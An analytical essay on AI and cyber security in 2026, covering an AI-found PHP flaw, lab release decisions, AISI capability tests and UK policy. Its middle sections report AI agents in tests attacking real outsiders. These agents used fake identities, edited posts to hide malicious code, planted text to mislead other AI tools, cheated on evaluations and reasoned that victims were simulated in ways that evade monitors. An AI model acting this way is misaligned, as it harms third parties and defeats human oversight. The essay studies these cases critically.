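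|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 12,500 | 87,000 |
| 3 days | 100 | 63,000 |
| 16 hours | Almost none | 12,500 |

If AI cuts the attackers' time from 30 days to two, owners have to install patches 15 times as fast just to be as safe as before. Few organizations could do that, since they usually test a patch before installing it on an important system. The table also understates the risk, because its figures are based on every owner eventually installing the patch. If a fifth of them never do, at least 20,000 servers stay exposed no matter how quickly the others act.

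### How AI made an old PHP bug dangerous

A real race of this kind took place in the autumn of 2026. The programming language PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. Its maintainers had known since 2024 that PHP could leave half-finished data in memory when it ran out of space, but had found no way to exploit this and no good fix. On 30 July 2026, researchers at the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models, and within two weeks they had found a way to take over a server, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026).

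Calif reported the flaw on 11 August. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026) reports that another security company, Wiz, found it independently eight days later with help from Google and OpenAI models. Since two friendly teams found the flaw so close together, a hostile one could plausibly have found it too. The maintainers needed until 21 October to finish the patch, which required major changes to the core of PHP. They released it a day early because details had leaked.

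Attackers reacted almost at once. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The British government took down 32 online services, largely as a precaution. But defenders had used their two months to prepare. Cloudflare had turned on protection for its customers about nine hours before the announcement, and the group that maintains PHP said a few days later that it had seen no successful attack. Amazon's security team said that hackers were "broadly" exploiting the flaw, though it may have been counting attempts rather than successful attacks.

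Many sites could not simply install the patch. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites* reported that more than a third of PHP sites ran versions too old for the official fix to cover. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) put the share at 73 percent, but it also said those sites ran PHP 7, which Protos put at 27 percent, so the higher figure may be an error. The Tom's Hardware article also reported that the organization responsible for the software has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

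The PHP case is a better example of "untold consequences" than anything in Keast-Butler's lecture. For two years the bug was close to harmless because nobody could exploit it. It became an emergency when AI models improved, although nobody had changed the faulty code. Tom's Hardware pointed out that, without AI, the flaws might never have been exploitable. Calif's researcher, Ryan Austin, said he had used only models and tools that other people could get, but he cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts". Testers could have measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol attacked software before its release, but they could hardly have predicted what an expert would do with it in one part of PHP.

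### The outages of November 2026

Less than a month later, a series of failures hit large American organizations. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* lists them. On 11 November, Microsoft's email and office services went down around the world. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had a software fault on 16 November, and the next day Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had problems.

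The NSA lost an internal network that carries classified messages during what it said was routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the failure was caused by installing patches for the PHP flaw, and that some systems had not come back as expected after their upgrades. Both accounts can be true, because organizations often install patches during planned maintenance. The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) reports that the NSA had itself told others in October to prepare for immediate updates and to take vulnerable systems offline if they could not patch them promptly.

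If Clayton is right, a company's release of an AI model led to a series of attempts to make computers safer, which helped to shut down a spy agency's network. Researchers used the model to make an old bug exploitable, maintainers fixed the bug, and the fix contributed to the shutdown.

The other outages are much weaker evidence. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun to install in the summer, and said that neither AI nor AI agents caused it. It did not say what the fix was for. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) mentions a newspaper report that Wall Street executives had privately told members of Congress that fixes for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems, but Reuters could not verify the report. Staff cuts are another possible factor,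 but their role is equally unproven.

T.J. Marlin, who runs a technology company in Utah, told the Los Angeles Times (*'It's not fine'*, 2026) that so many failures in a week were "statistically improbable" as pure coincidence. Whether he is right depends on how often large organizations have outages, and he gave no figure. Reporters also look harder for outages after the first two or three. Senator Mark Warner made the more modest claim that AI pressures organizations to patch enormous numbers of systems at once. That pressure is real whether or not it caused most of the November failures.

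### Two cases of restraint

Technology companies do not always release what they build, though Keast-Butler's sentence about them could give that impression. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor in two ways in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

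In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a lazy model that stops at every obstacle and one that pushes past every obstacle and sometimes goes where it should not. GPT-6.1 Astra had become both less lazy and less obedient. Such changes are one reason fast releases are risky. Good results for one version are weak evidence about the next, so a company has to repeat its tests for each release, and monthly releases would leave less time for each round of testing.

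OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, and the news came out a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. So testing can stop a launch even when the timing is awkward. It is harder to tell how strict the tests are, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. The decision was narrower than some headlines implied, because OpenAI went on refining the underlying model for use in later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

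Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but weakened its hacking ability first. In October 2026 the company said it had removed hacking material from two stages of the model's training while keeping general programming skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. This approach makes sense for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can remove a filter, but to restore a missing skill they have to find suitable data and train the model again.

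Filtering still has a modest effect. K3.1 Pro fails about twice as often as the unfiltered version, but it completes four tasks in five and is better at hacking than the model it replaced. An attacker can also retry after a failure, which helps if failures are partly bad luck and not always on the same hard tasks. Removing the data seems to slow the growth of a dangerous skill without reversing it, perhaps because so much of hacking is ordinary programming. Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Each stronger model from a rival raises the level of capability that Moonshot can release under that standard.

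### The case for early and wide release

Many people who work on these models think that withholding them can be more dangerous than releasing them. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that AI models around the world are becoming able to automate parts of real attacks, and that organizations must strengthen their security before typical attackers have those abilities. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* makes a similar appeal on behalf of hospitals, water treatment plants and other services. OpenAI sells the models it wants defenders to use, but the argument does not depend on that. If other companies will soon have equally capable models, a company that withholds its own gains only a delay, which defenders can't use well unless some of them get access to the model.

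Staged release is a compromise between these positions, but its weakness is that someone has to choose who gets access first. About 200 organizations had joined Project Glasswing by June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. A large bank can get early access much more easily than a small town's water company. Moonshot makes a related argument for open weights, which is that they let anyone inspect old software that nobody else has looked at.

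The evidence suggests that wide access helps most when people use a model on code they control. The customers who patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks could fix their code without persuading a volunteer to read a report or waiting for strangers to install an update. Wide access helps much less with software like PHP, where a few people write the patch and millions of others have to install it. Patching may take defenders months, during which attackers can already use the model.

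Supporters of early release also say that real use reveals faults that tests miss. Claude's tendency to overrate flaws is a small example. Before the launch, experts hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with Claude's ratings in 89 percent of the 198 reports they reviewed. Maintainers' disagreement with the ratings emerged only once Anthropic sent reports to real projects. A restricted release was enough to reveal this, so the argument supports giving some outsiders early access more strongly than it supports giving everyone access.

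Keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe either. Many of the publicly known incidents with OpenAI's agents in 2026 involved internal models that the company never meant to release, according to Mint. In the most serious incident, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be taking a cyber security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Keast-Butler complained about the products that companies release, but a ban on releasing the models involved would not have prevented this break-in.

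## Growing autonomy and the claim that AI cannot be stopped

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Keast-Butler described no such danger in her lecture, although one sentence could cover it. She said that "as AI gains increased autonomy" everyone has a duty to harness and secure it. Autonomy can lead to harm in two ways. One is misuse, where a person directs an autonomous system to do harm, as the Chinese hackers did with Claude in 2025. The other is harm that the operator did not intend, often done while the system is working on a legitimate task. Researchers treat unintended harm as a failure of alignment, which AISI (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Greater autonomy lets each hacker get more done, and it also makes unintended harm harder to catch because the operator checks fewer steps.

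In the text ThePrint published, every attack Keast-Butler mentioned has a person or a government behind it, from Russian sabotage to Iranian strikes in the Gulf. She came closest to discussing unintended harm when she said that the AI revolution, with its better agents and greater autonomy, was "transforming the world with both promise and peril", but she did not describe the peril. This is a little surprising because she had just recalled the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke about both misuse "by bad actors" and "losing control of AI completely" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

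One likely reason for the omission is that GCHQ mainly deals with adversaries. Another is that there were few public examples in May. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had already gained access to a real company's systems during a test in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), but Anthropic did not discover this until August.

Misuse and unintended behavior by AI agents need different remedies. A developer can fight misuse by training its model to refuse to help hackers and by banning their accounts. Neither measure helps when an honest customer's agent does something the customer didn't intend. In that case, the operator needs to limit what the agent can access, monitor it, and be able to stop it quickly. GCHQ would need to do the same if it built the AI cyber defense that Keast-Butler announced.

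### How AISI measures autonomy

Autonomy depends on both what a model can do alone and what people permit it to do, and AISI measures only the first. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in the weeks before the lecture, measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model can finish without help. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes.

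Each task asks the model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran each model on all the tasks and calculated its time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

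In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses a similar method for software work in general, and its results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

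Two models then exceeded the trend. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did so on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. At the February rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would take almost two years to reach eight hours. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a little over six months after it released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. AISI said it could not yet tell whether the two models were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend.

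The longest task in the test takes an expert 12 hours, so the test cannot measure how far beyond that the best models could go. Without the token limit, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The upper end also depends on those six long tasks, and AISI has timed people on only a few of them. The trend up to February is more robust, since leaving out any one model keeps the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

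The token limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do, and recent models gain the most from a higher limit. In later work on computing budgets, AISI found that raising the limit also changes how fast frontier models appear to improve, so the doubling time depends partly on the limit AISI chose. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Any cheating the testers missed would inflate the scores.

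AISI's cyber ranges are closer to real attacks. One, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. But the simulated networks are small and undefended, and AISI starts the model inside them, so a 60 percent success rate there is weak evidence of how the model would perform against a bank with a security team.

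Good evidence therefore supported Keast-Butler's phrase "greater system autonomy", at least for what models can do alone. AISI staff soon saw what can happen when people also give a capable model a lot of freedom.

### The test that reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times across seven models, asking them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

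In the worst case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge and turned to an unrelated public software project. It submitted malicious code, looked into the project's maintainers, and invented several identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted text meant to mislead other AI coding tools. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

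A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert.

AISI had switched off or left out several safeguards. It had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which is normal when testing the limits of what a model can do. It had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. Nobody was watching the runs live. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI learned of them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then shut everything down within an hour.

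AISI had left a way out of the environment, so the model did not break out of a sealed one. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge look impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits. Both facts partly excuse the model's conduct, but AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. AISI also stressed that such configurations are not on sale. The missing filters would probably have stopped a public version of the model much earlier because the task involved hacking, but an agent that harms a stranger during other work might not trigger them.

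### What the replays found

Mythos 5 may have thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. During the original run, its written reasoning referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI tested this explanation by replaying the attack with simulated tools, so nothing the model did could reach the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

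An agent on a long task regularly summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers stopped the original run just before the model submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements into its summary. These said or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet connection was real. The researchers then let the model continue. In separate copies of the run, they asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

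After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it still attacked. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every sample. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it still did so in three of 25 samples. Missing information evidently did not fully explain the attacks.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training had taught the model to give the right answer to a direct question more reliably than to behave well during a long, difficult task, but they lacked the details of Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. When Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of them, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub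 project in test*.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning". It makes supervision harder because companies often use software to check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, and a model that has concluded its victim is fictional leaves few such signs. Anthropic's own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident for that reason.

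A note in a summary is arguably a weak way to give an order. The researchers concede that operators usually set limits in their original instructions, which may carry more weight. The explicit ban also helped a great deal, working in 22 of 25 samples. But it failed in the other three, and a failure rate of about one in eight is too high for an instruction not to attack a third party.

### How common the behavior is

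AISI built 100 simulated challenges to find out whether other models would do the same. Each challenge had a permitted target and a way to attack an outsider instead. AISI tested eight models, all with their cyber filters off. The table shows how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
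| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

OpenAI's models behaved worse as they became more capable, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's improved after Mythos 5. Neither trend is clear-cut. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so its perfect score may reflect a lack of skill more than good conduct. Anthropic's newer models suspected that they were taking an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in just 2 percent of its runs. A model that recognizes such a test may behave well only for that reason.

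GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89 percent of runs, it correctly identified its tool results as fake in its reasoning, so it might be more careful with real people. But Mythos 5 also described its victims as simulated in its reasoning when they were real. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model has noticed the simulation.

Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for similar cases. Of these, 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had got into outsiders' systems, and no others as serious. In all four, a company that built tests for Anthropic had connected Claude to the internet by mistake, after Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no connection. Claude itself did the closer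 reading, which is a weakness in the method. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

Four cases among millions and nine runs out of 43 can both be right, because most transcripts record ordinary work, whereas AISI had set a very hard task and sometimes made it harder by accident. AISI thinks models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. If so, the risk is concentrated in long, difficult jobs that people leave an agent to finish alone, and people will be more tempted to hand over such jobs as time horizons grow.

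### The case for "unstoppable"

Keast-Butler gave no reason for calling AI "an unstoppable force", but she could have made a strong case, starting with competition between companies. A developer that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to rivals that carry on. Metreweli, the head of MI6, put annual corporate spending on AI at two trillion dollars, according to Infostart's *A brit titkosszolgálat feje az MI miatt aggódik* (2026).

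Governments are in much the same position. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has made beating China in AI a national priority and said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. British ministers had also treated AI as inevitable well before the lecture. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, said in *Peter Kyle’s Mansion House Speech 2025* that "AI is going to happen" in every country "from Britain to North Korea". Armies and spy agencies want AI too, and GCHQ's own use of frontier AI adds to the demand that makes it hard to stop.

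The claim that AI cannot be stopped is hardest to rebut for open-weight models. In 2026 AISI found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If every developer of closed models shut down, people could still run the open models they had already downloaded, and no government could collect all the copies.

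That argument proves only that nobody can take back the abilities AI already has, not that nobody can prevent new ones. Training a frontier model takes huge data centers, which are expensive and hard to hide, and only a few companies have them. The gap between open and closed models also shows how closely developers of open models keep up while someone is ahead of them, and they may not move as fast alone.

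Events soon after the lecture also count against the claim that AI cannot be stopped. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company had to suspend access to them. Kumari reports that the government had lifted the controls by the end of the month. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes them as effectively a ban on foreign users. The controls were brief and covered only two models, but a government had stopped a leading company from supplying its best products.

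### What the company pauses achieved

Developers have also paused their own work. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. It halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's frontier training now runs without a live internet connection and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

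Anthropic followed on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. The essay also proposed principles for legislation, including independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026).

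So companies can stop, at least for a while, but stopping may make little difference. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modeled Anthropic's training delay in December and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of a six-week delay. The estimate is a forecast that nobody can check yet, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its rivals have not promised to wait.

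The estimate covers only one company delaying one stage of its work, so it does not prove that nothing can slow AI. If all the leading developers waited six weeks together, no rival would be using the time to catch up, and much more of the delay should remain. The weak effect of a pause by one company is an argument for agreements between companies or governments. It also shows why such agreements are hard to reach, since each party gains by continuing while the others stop.

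"Unstoppable" could mean that nobody can halt AI everywhere and for good, which is probably true in practice because it would take lasting agreement among governments that distrust one another. It could also mean that nobody can slow AI down, which is much more doubtful. If it means that nobody can steer AI, it is false, because people have already changed what AI systems can do or reach. OpenAI changed how it trains its models after its September pause, Moonshot took hacking material out of its training data, and AISI now requires its staff to justify giving an agent internet access.

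Keast-Butler plainly believed that AI could be steered, since she spoke of a duty to "harness and secure" it. Kyle likewise said in his speech that "AI is going to happen" but that the government could shape how it does. Neither addressed whether a government might try to slow AI down until its safeguards caught up.

### Burnham's line in the sand

By 30 November that possibility was much closer to official policy. Burnham told a committee of MPs that day that nations must agree on one principle, that humans always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains that he feared a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. A model would help design a better one, which would help design the next,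 with people doing less each round.

He relied on a letter from AISI, which believed, while remaining highly uncertain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a blunter passage, which says of current safety techniques that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". AISI had spent the previous four months studying a case in which those techniques failed on an existing model.

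Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails when Britain hosts its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public, for instance in science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Only the last guardrail deals directly with misuse, which had been Keast-Butler's main concern.

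"Control" will need a definition. At AISI in July, people could stop the agents at any moment and did so within an hour of looking, but for up to three days before that they did not know anything was wrong. An agreement that required only an off switch would have been satisfied throughout. Burnham's wording is better because it includes noticing the problem, but that is the difficult part, particularly if a model's reasoning makes its conduct look innocent.

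The timetable is also a weakness, because the summit is a year away and AISI wrote in its letter that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, so that discussion can begin. The larger obstacle is the United States, where most of the companies concerned are based and whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Without American support, a compact could still be useful, for example by settling what incident reports should contain, but it would not bind the most important developers.

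### The head of MI6 in Doha

Metreweli took up the same theme at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December. She discussed misuse, saying MI6 was tracking the risk that AI would speed up the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. But she also spoke of "imminent" self-improvement and the need for mechanisms to keep AI's abilities from outpacing people's capacity to oversee them. She said the leaders of the main AI companies had promised human supervision and that this promise "needs to be made concrete", according to LBC's *MI6 tracking ‘potentially catastrophic risks’ linked to AI*.

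Wickham's *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger* lists three requests Metreweli made of developers from the United States to China: open their models to independent testing, give priority to defenses against AI, and "keep a human at the decision point". bdnews24's *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) adds that she compared testing before release with practice in aviation and medicine. In those industries, however, a regulator can keep a product off the market. She expected regulation to lag behind the technology and asked developers not to wait to be compelled.

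Voluntary testing has proved fragile. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out, and ITPro could not get an explanation from the company. British officials feared that American developers were turning protectionist. AISI eventually tested the model, since Mythos 5.1 appears in its October results, but by then approved customers had been able to use it for weeks.

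Metreweli also called for crisis hotlines with China and shared incident reporting. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said, as quoted in *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (Pylas, 2026). China matters because, in her view, its laboratories lead in open-weight models.

AISI's incident shows what a hotline might be for. AISI, a British government body, ran agents that tried to deceive strangers and insert malicious code into their software. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily have taken the attack for a British operation, and an ordinary denial would have done little to convince it otherwise. A direct line and a habit of reporting such accidents might make a truthful explanation easier to believe. They would help only once the operator knew what its agents had done, which took AISI up to three days.

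She also contrasted the two trillion dollars that companies spend on AI with AISI's annual budget of £80 million, which she put at 0.004 percent of that sum. Her percentage seems to come from dividing pounds by dollars, and the correct figure is closer to 0.005 percent. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of the two trillion presumably goes on chips and buildings, and the companies also pay for their own safety research.

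Some of this repeated earlier language. In 2023 Sunak had announced an agreement between governments and companies to test new models before release, and China had signed the summit's statement on AI risks. *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (Metreweli, 2025) had also focused on human agency. The change between May and December 2026 was mainly in emphasis. In May the head of GCHQ told companies and researchers to work "at the speed of the frontier" and said the country must go "as fast as we can", with its eyes open. By early December the prime minister and the head of MI6 were asking what developers should have to do before going any faster.

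Neither of them called for a halt, and Burnham insisted that the outlook was not "all doom". They could agree with Keast-Butler that Britain should strengthen its defenses quickly. But Metreweli's request for a human at the decision point is hard to reconcile with GCHQ's plan for AI agents that defend the country at machine speed, because a person cannot approve each step of a defense that has to react in less than a second. GCHQ could let people decide in advance which actions the agents may take, such as disconnecting a British computer, and require approval for anything else. People would then set the rules but not make each decision, and the plan would depend on agents following the rules even when a task gets difficult.

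## Who is responsible for security: government, business and citizens

Keast-Butler said everyone has a duty to secure AI. She said businesses have to act immediately, which includes keeping to the NCSC's timetable, which runs to 2035, for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break. Society in general, she said, has to build security into new technology and protect its supply chains. She asked households to switch from passwords to passkeys, and asked technology companies and researchers that don't yet work with GCHQ to start. In return, according to the text ThePrint published, GCHQ offers its advice, a planned automated defense, and its "insights and strong security focus" to improve commercial products.

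Officials often call security a shared responsibility, though citizens can prevent far fewer attacks than the companies whose products they use. The phrase appears in *Tough new laws to strengthen the UK's defences against cyber attacks*, the government's announcement of a new cyber security bill. According to Professional Security's *RUSI Annual Security Lecture 2026, comment* (2026), the NCSC's Richard Horne said in June 2026 that "there are no spectators", from boardrooms to "sofas at home".

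### How a passkey works

A password is a secret shared by the user and the website, so a thief can get it from either. A passkey involves no shared secret. When someone sets one up, their phone or computer creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays on the device, or in a password manager that copies it in encrypted form to the person's other devices. The website receives only the public key.

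To log the person in, the website sends their device a random number called a challenge. The device looks for a passkey for that website's address, asks for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and uses the private key to sign the challenge. The fingerprint never leaves the device. The website checks the signature with the public key. This method of signing and checking is public-key cryptography, which Keast-Butler said GCHQ pioneered in the 1970s.

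Passkeys protect very well against phishing. A person may not notice that a page imitating their bank has a slightly wrong address, but their device has no passkey for that address to give the page. This protection matters more now that language models write fluent phishing messages. Attackers also can't guess a passkey or try one stolen from another site, and a thief who copies the website's records gets only public keys, which are useless for logging in.

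Passkeys do not stop every attack. After a person logs in, most websites store a small file, called a cookie, on the device to keep them logged in. Malicious software on the device can copy the cookie, which lets an attacker into the account without the passkey. Many services also keep the old password as a backup or let a help desk reset an account, so a criminal can steal or guess the password or deceive the help desk. Nor does a passkey protect a customer whom a fraudster persuades to transfer money, or a website with a flaw in its software, such as the PHP flaw of October 2026.

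In April 2026 the NCSC announced that it would begin recommending passkeys wherever a service supports them and two-step verification elsewhere (NCSC, *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*, 2026). So Keast-Butler was repeating fairly new official advice. Households can use passkeys only where companies support them.

### Why companies spend too little on security

Companies often leave known weaknesses in place because someone else bears much of the loss. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, gave an example in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, whereas British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security.

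The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover shows the same problem on a larger scale. The carmaker lost more than $260 million directly, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a nonprofit that rates the severity of cyber attacks, estimated that the attack cost the whole economy £1.9 billion, including lost sales, and that the company would bear a little over half. The rest fell on suppliers and other businesses that had no say in its security. The government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to keep the company and its suppliers going. A company has little financial reason to consider its suppliers' losses when it sets its security budget, and it may also disregard some of its own if it expects the government to rescue it.

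Buyers also struggle to tell secure products from insecure ones. George Akerlof described the result for used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who cannot judge quality will pay only the price of an average car, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average gets worse. Software buyers are in an even weaker position because the seller often doesn't know how secure the product is either. Even OpenBSD's developers missed a flaw for 27 years. A company that delays a product for six months to make it safer has higher costs and little to show customers for it.

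The NCSC's annual review included an essay on market incentives (NCSC, 2024), and the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, complained the same year that the market does not reward companies for building secure products.

### One fix or a million precautions

An example with invented numbers shows how much the losses from an attack depend on who acts to prevent it. Suppose a company has sold a million home cameras with a flaw that lets attackers in. Each year attackers hit 2 percent of the owners and cost each victim £150, for a total of £3 million. The company could prevent 95 percent of that loss by fixing the flaw for £500,000. Or each owner could spend ten minutes, worth £2, changing a setting that would protect them completely, but perhaps only 30 percent would do it.

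| Who acts | Cost | Loss prevented in a year | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company, once | £500,000 | £2.85 million | £2.35 million |
| 30 percent of owners | £600,000 | £0.9 million | £0.3 million |
| Every owner | £2 million | £3 million | £1 million |

The company's fix is better even if every owner would otherwise take the precaution, because a million owners spending £2 each would spend four times what the fix costs. But if the flaw costs the company itself only £100,000 in complaints and lost sales, it would lose £400,000 by fixing the cameras, so it won't fix them unless a law, a fine or a lawsuit makes inaction more expensive. The owners' inaction is also understandable, because each would be spending £2 to avoid an expected loss of £3 from a problem most of them will never have.

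This supports a common objection that shared responsibility leaves too much to the people least able to act. A camera's owner cannot read its code or make the manufacturer issue a patch. Asking everyone to take responsibility can also give suppliers an excuse, since some customer will always have failed to change a setting.

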